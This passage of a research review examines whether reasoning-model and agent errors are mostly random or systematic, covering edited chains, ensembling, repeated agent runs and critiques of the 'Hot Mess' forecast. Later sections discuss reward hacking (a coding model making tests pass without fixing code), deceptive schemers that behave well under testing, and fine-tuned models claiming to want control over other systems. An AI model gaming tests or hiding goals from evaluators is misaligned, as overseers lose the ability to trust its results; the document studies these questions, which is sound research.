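The researchers then edited 80 chains from DeepSeek's R1 and 160 from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. All 240 had ended in a wrong answer. They cut each chain off after a failed branch and let the model continue eight times. They also tried it with the branch removed, and with a short summary in its place. The percentages of continuations that reached the right answer were:

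| | Branch kept | Branch removed | Branch summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, first failed branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek R1, last failed branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, first failed branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, last failed branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that a failed attempt keeps influencing a model after it backtracks. If so, an early random choice has lasting effects. Continuations of one chain might then agree on a wrong answer, while another chain with a different failed branch leads to a different answer. This would appear as variance across independent samples.

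Selecting chains that ended incorrectly exaggerates the benefit of cutting failed branches. Such a chain probably had some bad luck, and going back to an earlier point undoes part of it even if failed branches are harmless on average. Summaries reduce this problem a little because they keep the information that an approach failed. However, replacing gpt-oss-120b's first failed branch with a summary gained only 1.5 points over leaving the branch in. Making the same cuts in chains that ended correctly would show how much of the gain comes from the selection.

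### Where chains go wrong, and whether they recover

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, split a 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning on competition mathematics into short segments to find where it first went wrong. Google's Gemini 3 Pro labelled each segment valid or invalid, and people checked the labels. More than 85% of the points where reasoning turned invalid were in the first 30% of the chain. The model then usually continued for a long time with steps that followed sensibly from the mistake, which made incorrect chains much longer than correct ones.

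This supports the idea that mistakes can make a chain longer, as well as longer chains leading to more mistakes. But the 85% figure partly results from measuring an error's position as a fraction of the chain's final length. An error at segment 20 is halfway through a chain that stops at segment 40, but only a fifth of the way through if it leads to 80 more segments after it. Counting segments from the start would avoid this.

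The team also returned to the last valid segment of each failed chain and sampled several new continuations. In just over 20% of cases, at least one continuation reached the correct answer, so the original failure depended on a chance choice at that point. In the other cases, every new continuation failed, so the model may have been unable to solve the problem, or may have taken an unhelpful approach before making any outright error. Resampling from just before the mistake therefore did not easily fix most of this small model's failures on hard problems.

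Larger models working on problems they can solve recover much better. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) disturbed correct chains from nine open-weight reasoning models. They inserted seven kinds of disturbance, including a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, random characters and a paragraph from Wikipedia, at five points between 10% and 90% of the way through. The model then continued each altered chain eight times.

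In most conditions, at least five of the eight continuations were correct for nearly all problems. Recovery was weaker after early disturbances and stronger in larger models. Recovering from noise and misleading text could make the reasoning more than 200% longer. A long chain may therefore be one in which the model has recovered from a disturbance, which fits the finding that longer attempts on GPQA are about as accurate as shorter ones.

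These results are compatible with those from Feng and colleagues' edited chains. All nine models had already solved the 600 mathematics problems, so their reasoning tended strongly towards the right answer, whereas the failed branches came from chains that hadn't reached it. An inserted sentence may also be easier for a model to reject than a plausible mistake of its own. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which describes a similar method, acknowledges that no model would spontaneously write some of the inserted statements. It distinguishes continuations that silently bypass the altered step, those that correct it and those that carry the error forward. Counting these outcomes on questions of different difficulty, with errors that models really make, would show how often a random slip persists.

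### What the word "Wait" can tell us

The word "Wait" may be a sign of self-correction, so Hägele and colleagues counted how often Qwen3 wrote it. The results were inconclusive because the count rose with the variance share only on MMLU. The researchers suggested that the MMLU result might indicate overcautious checking, but did not investigate further.

The number of times a model expresses doubt doesn't show whether the doubt led to a useful correction. von Recum and colleagues found that expressions such as "wait" or "let me check" were central to recovery. Accuracy fell when they paraphrased a chain to keep its content but remove much of this language. Yet among ordinary chains for the same question, Feng and colleagues found that most models were less accurate when they spent a larger share of the text reviewing earlier work. Both findings can be true if mistakes cause doubt and doubt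 helps a model that has made a mistake. One could test this by sampling the model's answer just before and just after each "wait" and recording whether the correct answer became more common.

### Averaging several samples

The most direct way to remove random error is *ensembling*, which combines several samples into one answer. Hägele and colleagues drew 320 samples from o4-mini for each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities the samples gave to each option. For each ensemble size $E$, up to 32, they formed ten ensembles with no samples in common and calculated bias and variance across the ten.

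In the Brier decomposition, variance fell in proportion to $1/E$ and bias stayed the same. This is what theory predicts for independent samples, because averaging leaves the mean answer where it was and reduces the scatter around it. If a single sample has a variance share of $v$, the share for an ensemble is

$$\frac{v}{v+E(1-v)}.$$

Suppose a single sample has an error of 1.00, made up of 0.60 variance and 0.40 squared bias. Averaging eight samples reduces the variance to $0.60/8=0.075$ and leaves the squared bias unchanged, so the error falls to 0.475 and the variance share to 0.16. Going from eight samples to 32 takes four times as much compute but reduces the error only to 0.42, because almost all of the remaining error is systematic.

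The KL bias fell slightly as the ensembles grew. The team attributes this to the tiny amount they add to every probability before taking logarithms. Their averaging method could also contribute. They combined probabilities with an ordinary mean, but the KL decomposition defines bias with a geometric mean, which responds differently to extreme values. Only the Brier bias must stay constant when probabilities are combined with an ordinary mean.

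Users who need a single answer often take a majority vote, which behaves differently from an average. If a model gives the correct letter in 60% of samples and one wrong letter in the rest, a vote of nine samples is right 73% of the time, but this falls to 27% if the percentages are reversed. Voting makes the answer more consistent in both cases, but in the second it turns random errors into systematic ones. Graham and colleagues found that the KL variance share stays near 1 for one-letter answers whenever the plurality answer is correct, so it can hide the improvement in the first case.

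Voting helped only marginally on the running-total task, far less than reasoning did. Sinha and colleagues had Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters answer each turn several times without reasoning, and used the most common answer. They drew enough samples to match the total number of tokens in written-out reasoning. If a model usually gets a turn right and its mistakes are independent, voting should remove most of them. The small gain suggests that many mistakes recurred across samples of the same turn, perhaps because all the samples followed the same history.

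### When actions can't be undone

Hägele and colleagues note that ensembling is impractical for systems that act in the world, because they usually can't reset the world and try again. An agent that sends eight versions of an email, for example, can't average them afterwards. Hägele and colleagues expect other kinds of error correction to reduce the random share too, but they tested only ensembling and larger reasoning budgets.

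An agent can still make repeated attempts if its environment can be copied. A coding agent, for example, can work on eight copies of a project and keep the one that does best on a set of tests. Selecting one result is better than averaging here, because the average of two different repairs may not be a working program. Selection also works for reasoning. Feng and colleagues sampled 64 chains for each problem from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, and kept the chain with the lowest fraction of failed steps. This raised accuracy by roughly 5–13% compared with choosing a chain at random.

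Without such a copy, an agent can at least sample its next decision several times before it acts and, if the samples disagree, ask a person. This catches randomness in the current decision but not a mistake already in the agent's history, because every sample starts from that same history. For example, an agent that has confused two customers may decide to refund the wrong one in eight samples out of eight.

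Removing old mistakes from the history could help. In the running-total task, models kept going for longer when Sinha and colleagues showed them only the most recent turns. The method suits this task because the latest total contains everything the model needs. In most real work, an agent that forgets earlier steps will also lose information it needs later.

Asking a model to check itself is less dependable. The same researchers told models to check the previous total before each new turn. Gemma 3, which wrote out its steps, became more accurate at first, but the checks used up the available text length and its accuracy later collapsed more sharply. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

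Zhu and colleagues propose intervening only when a model seems unsure. If the entropy of the next-token probabilities is unusually high at the start of a new step, their software tries three short continuations and keeps the one with the lowest average entropy. They report more reliable results on several benchmarks. But low entropy measures confidence rather than correctness, so if the model has a firm misconception, this rule could favour that misconception.

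Interrupting an agent can also do harm. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) compares matched runs with and without interventions such as rolling the agent back. Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps of runs that would otherwise have succeeded immediately. A single rollback often led the agent to abandon a correct answer and start an unnecessary search, which triggered further interventions until the run had used up its limit. The proposed remedy is to wait at least two steps before intervening, but that would leave early actions unchecked even when they can't be undone.

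## Has the finding been reproduced, and does it extend to newer models?

Searches up to October 2026 found no study from outside the original team that drew new samples and measured the variance share against reasoning length or number of actions, and no study by anyone that did so on the frontier models of 2026. The re-analysis by Graham and colleagues uses the original answers and deals only with model size. Several newer studies ran models repeatedly for other reasons, and a few publish enough numbers to roughly estimate how much of an agent's error was random. Those estimates are well below half.

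| Claim about the variance share | Models in the original test | Re-analysis of the same answers | New data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher on questions with longer reasoning | Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini, Qwen3 | None found | None that sorts questions by length |
| Higher in longer attempts at the same question | Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini, Qwen3 | None found | Related results on small models, partly in agreement |
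| Higher on tasks with more actions | Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini | None found | Repeated runs vary, but no study sorts them by actions |
| Falls with model size on easy questions | Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3 | None on the easy groups alone | Loosely in agreement |
| Steady or rising with model size on hard questions | Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3 | Share rises in two families, four other measures fall in all three | None found |

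### New data on reasoning length

The nearest thing to a new test of length is a training experiment. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained many versions of three small models, with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, and penalised long answers more heavily in some versions than in others. One of their methods reduces an answer's reward in proportion to its length, with a larger penalty on problems the model usually solves. Training was otherwise matched, so the versions differed mainly in how much they wrote.

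Accuracy rose with average length, peaked, then levelled off or fell. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, the best penalised version of one model reached 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens, while the version without a penalty reached 19.5% with over 12,000. The team then sampled each problem several times and measured how often the plurality answer was correct and how often samples differed from it. They call the second quantity mode leakage, which is the same as the flip rate.

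The versions that wrote the most had a correct plurality answer on more problems, but they also had a higher flip rate. For single answers, the KL variance share of a set is roughly the flip rate divided by the error rate, so the share has to rise wherever the flip rate rises and accuracy stays the same. Where accuracy falls, the share probably rises too, because the plurality answer is wrong on fewer problems and so less of the error can come from bias.

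This supports the claim about length at the long end of the range. It also changes the explanation from Ghosal and colleagues, who assumed that a model's average answer stays the same while the scatter around it grows, because in these models the average moved towards the correct answer.

The pattern is less clear for the shortest outputs. In three of the four settings that Nohara and colleagues detail, the flip rate was also high in the versions that wrote the least, apparently because their samples hadn't converged on any answer. As outputs lengthen, the flip rate and the error rate both fall, so the random share of the error could rise or fall.

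The design has two weaknesses as a test of length. Every point on the curve is a separately trained model, and a penalty may change how a model reasons as well as how long it reasons. Training also capped answers at about 16,000 tokens. If the evaluation used a similar limit, the versions that wrote the most would have had more unfinished attempts, which could raise the flip rate even if the completed answers were no more scattered.

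Another new dataset seems at first to show the opposite. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, which leaves their weights unchanged. The 8-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models answered every problem in five benchmarks eight times in each mode. Althoubi then calculated the collision index, the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem are identical.

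In all ten comparisons, the index was higher with reasoning on. For the larger model on GPQA-Diamond, it rose from 0.61 to 0.74. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the two modes failed on different problems. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems that both modes got wrong at least twice. Nine comparisons had enough of these problems, and the index rose in all nine.

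The collision index looks only at wrong answers, but it has a simple relation to the Brier variance share. For one question with success rate $p$ and collision index $C$,

$$\text{variance share}=1-\frac{(1-p)(1+C)}{2}.$$

If a model is right half the time in both modes, a rise in $C$ from 0.61 to 0.74 lowers variance's share of the error from 0.60 to 0.56. But if reasoning also raises the success rate to 65%, that share rises to 0.69. A model's mistakes can therefore become more alike while variance accounts for a larger share of its error.

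The switch also compares reasoning with no reasoning, rather than short reasoning with long. Althoubi makes this distinction when discussing the "Wait" experiment, in which answers scattered only after the researchers had forced models past their natural stopping point. All these results would fit an explanation in which some reasoning makes a model's answers more consistent, whether right or wrong, and too much makes them less consistent again. The U-shaped flip rates match this explanation, although the experiments used different models and different ways of changing length.

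In Althoubi's tests on MATH-500, a majority vote over eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors that a single sample makes, for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. On the other four benchmarks, it removed about 16% for the reasoning models and 9% for the rest. These modest gains suggest that most of the errors were on problems the models don't usually solve. Variance could still account for a large share of the error, since widely scattered wrong answers count as variance even when voting wouldn't produce the right answer.

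Althoubi cites Tan and colleagues (2025), who drew 15 samples per question and counted the questions on which every sample gave the same wrong answer. These errors stayed level or became more common as models grew. This is loosely consistent with the falling variance share on easy questions, where repeated mistakes make up more of the remaining error.

### Repeated runs of agents

Several studies have rerun agents on the same tasks, mostly to find out how reliable a single benchmark score is. The largest, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark from the original coding experiment. It tested three models, each with two different sets of supporting software. The measured success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few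 percent of their tokens, and these small early differences grew into different strategies.

Even at temperature 0, the standard deviation of the success rate exceeded 1.5 percentage points, which allows a rough estimate of the random share of the error. If the tasks vary independently, a standard deviation of 0.015 over 500 tasks implies an average within-task variance of about $500\times0.015^2\approx0.11$. If each task is scored as solved or failed and a model solves half of them (an invented figure), the error rate is 0.5 and the random share is $0.11/0.5$, or a little over 0.2. A larger standard deviation would mean a larger share.

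*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports repeated runs of more recent agents on 50 tasks. The score changed between runs on 18% of tasks for a model it calls GPT-Sol and on 46% for one it calls Sonnet. In an analysis of 87 tasks, the variance in Sonnet's scores was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between repeats of the same task. The correlation $\rho$ between two attempts at the same task, which separates consistency from accuracy, is therefore $0.143/0.183\approx0.78$.

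These numbers put a ceiling on the variance share. If scores run from 0 to 1, full marks are the target and $m$ is the mean score, then

$$\text{variance share}=\frac{0.040}{(1-m)^2+0.183}.$$

Scores between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above $m(1-m)$, so $m$ is at most about 0.76 and the share at most about 0.17. Most of this agent's error came from tasks on which it repeatedly scored badly. The variation was concentrated in a minority of tasks. Scores on a typical task hardly changed between repeats, while the tasks whose scores did change had a standard deviation of 0.35.

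Scores can vary widely between attempts even when most of the error is systematic. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on ordinary business software, a Gemini model scored 0.10, 0.10 and 0.70 in three attempts at an expense claim. Its mean score is 0.30. Measured against a perfect score of 1, the squared bias is 0.49 and the variance is 0.08, so variance makes up 14% of the squared error, or 21% after correcting for the small number of attempts. A Qwen model scored 0.80 on one attempt and 0.10 on another, while Doubao scored 0.10 every time, so its error was entirely systematic. *SaaS-Bench* attributes the swings to early choices, such as which application to open first.

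*ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on real AI research problems, cites Hägele and colleagues for a similar pattern of "incoherence". Its agent had some unusually good runs, but it beat the existing baseline on the main part of a problem in only 1 of 15 runs. When each run counts as a success or a failure, the variance share can't exceed the success rate, so on this measure it is at most 0.07. The agent's failure to beat the baseline was therefore highly repeatable, although its detailed scores varied more.

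These estimates don't contradict the original result, which is about how the share changes with the number of actions. But they are evidence against the blog's broader statement that errors on long tasks are "variance dominated", because most of the squared error seems to be systematic in all four cases.

Newer models have also improved less in consistency than in accuracy. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) covers 24 months of model releases and finds only small overall gains in reliability. The gains were moderate on τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and barely visible on GAIA. Models that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. This fits the weaker claim that greater capability doesn't reliably remove inconsistency. Part of the reason may be arithmetic, since an agent that used to fail a task every time becomes less consistent when it starts to succeed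 occasionally.

The same study found that agents used very different numbers of tokens from one run of a task to the next. A replication needs runs like these. Anyone with the 60,000 coding runs could check, without running a model again, whether the random share of error rises with the number of actions. They could sort the tasks by their average number of actions, or split each task's runs at the median.

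### Newer models on short, clear questions

The main study in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* includes models from 2026. Graham and colleagues wrote 175 questions designed so that a consistent agent would have no good reason to contradict itself. Each question has one natural reading, to rule out ambiguity, and either high stakes or a clear answer, to make indifference unlikely. One asks whether it is fine to drive home after four beers, and another asks what the model would do if it could copy itself to servers outside its developers' control. The models answered in their own words.

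The team collected 20 replies to each question and had their AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, sort them by position. The score is the entropy of the resulting groups:

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the fraction of replies in group $k$. One dissenting reply among 20 gives 0.20 nats, and an even split between two positions gives 0.69.

The 16 chat models, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, averaged 0.06 nats. Each model's replies held a single position on 71% to 94% of the questions. The grouping seems dependable. When the team shuffled the replies and judged them again, the judge gave the same verdict 92% of the time on whether a set held one position or several, and a much smaller judge model matched its verdicts equally often.

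This looks very different from the transcript in which Sonnet 4 switched between two answers about being disconnected. Newer models can't fully explain the difference, because both studies tested Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini. The studies also differ in their questions and in how free the models were to give a qualified answer instead of choosing A or B. Graham and colleagues conclude that ambiguity and indifference may explain some of the inconsistency others have reported in frontier models.

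But the study doesn't test the finding about length, because it doesn't compare short reasoning with long. The three models from the original experiments reasoned at low effort, and the researchers switched reasoning off in all the other models that have it. The questions are a few sentences long and don't require a chain of actions.

It doesn't measure a variance share either, and a model that gives the same dangerous advice 20 times gets a perfect score. Graham and colleagues also acknowledge that a low score doesn't guarantee that a model is coherent. They add that developers train their models to give fixed responses to many questions of this kind, which could favour the commercial models.

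One side experiment does involve longer answers. The team tested models fine-tuned on narrow sets of bad examples, such as insecure code, and these models contradicted themselves far more often. When the team rewrote the training examples for three of them to include reasoning, the spread of their answers fell by 0.16 to 0.33 nats. If longer reasoning always scattered a model's answers, the spread should have risen. However, the new examples changed more than length. For instance, the insecure-code model's score on grade-school mathematics recovered from 78% to 93%.

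### When the training objective is flawed

All the original tasks with a variance share have a known target, and Hägele and colleagues believe that none of the models' training objectives seriously conflicted with those targets. Where the objective is flawed, they expect systematic error to dominate, because better models don't reduce the difference between that objective and what people wanted.

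Suppose such a gap adds 0.1 to the squared bias however capable the model is, and the rest of the error is variance. If better models reduce the variance from 1.0 to 0.1 and then to 0.01, the variance share falls from 0.91 to 0.50 to 0.09. Without the gap, the share would stay at 1. The trend in the share therefore depends on a property of the training objective that the experiments held fixed.

The result also depends on the target researchers choose. A coding model might learn to make tests pass without fixing the program. It would make no errors as measured by the tests, so the method used for SWE-bench would miss the problem. If the target is instead what the developers wanted, the model fails in every run and all of its error is bias. By that same standard, a model that cheats in only three runs out of ten and fixes the program in the rest has a variance share of 0.7, so a bad objective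 produces consistent failures only when the model exploits it consistently.

The fine-tuned models give some evidence that bad training does not simply give a model a bad goal. One learned from examples that exploited a stated measure of success instead of doing the work, and another from code with hidden security flaws. Each model's replies were inconsistent, whereas a bad goal should have made them agree. The insecure-code model had a mean spread of 0.89 nats. The model trained to exploit measures of success said in one reply that it wanted control over other systems, and in another that it had no hidden goals.

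This evidence covers only what the models claim, because Graham and colleagues didn't measure how reliably they cheated on the kind of task they were trained on. The two models also lost a good deal of mathematical ability, so their contradictions may partly reflect damage to the models. Their training was also unusually narrow. When the team added an equal number of ordinary examples to the training data of two politically slanted models, those models' consistency returned to normal. Commercial training is much broader, so a flaw in its objective could well produce more consistent behaviour than these models show.

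### The forecast of industrial accidents

Hägele and colleagues forecast from their results that AI systems will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable misbehaviour, but will be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their blog post gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted by French poetry, and lets the reactor melt down. They argue that researchers should worry relatively more about badly chosen training objectives and about models that exploit them.

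*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that no result from the experiments could have justified conclusions about future systems. It also argues that the forecast rules out deceptive schemers by assumption. These are systems that behave well under testing in order to pursue another goal later. Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a system fits the framework as a case of bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted.

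His classification is correct, but it doesn't solve the measurement problem. While a schemer is behaving well, a benchmark records only its unintentional mistakes. If those are mostly random, the variance share is high, and we can't use it to distinguish the schemer from a hot mess with no hidden goal.

Another commenter pointed out that randomness can serve a goal, as when a good poker player bluffs unpredictably. The coding experiment partly avoids mistaking such randomness for error because it scores only results. But in many contests the best strategy is to mix one's moves, and results can still vary because even that strategy loses some rounds.

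A more sympathetic commenter thought a fair summary would call the results extremely weak evidence that more capable AI will be prone to confusion rather than scheming, but would welcome them as a way to study the question at all. That seems about right, because the forecast holds only if the length result extends to much more capable models, which nobody has tested, and if training objectives are sound, which the experiments assumed.

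The team accepted part of the criticism. One co-author agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the blog post and called parts of it sloppy. He said the team had put it together much more hastily than the paper, even though more people would read it.

The revised post is more careful in several places. It describes the results as "a piece of evidence" for the forecast instead of "evidence". A heading that announced a shift in alignment priorities now says that people should worry relatively more about reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the training objective). The revision also adds a paragraph on the need for well-defined targets and the difficulty of measuring hidden objectives.

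One edit instead makes a claim broader. The original said that larger models don't reliably reduce incoherence "on hard problems". The new version drops that qualifier, although incoherence did fall with model size on easy questions. The new version keeps the power-plant example, and the paper's abstract still contains the forecast.
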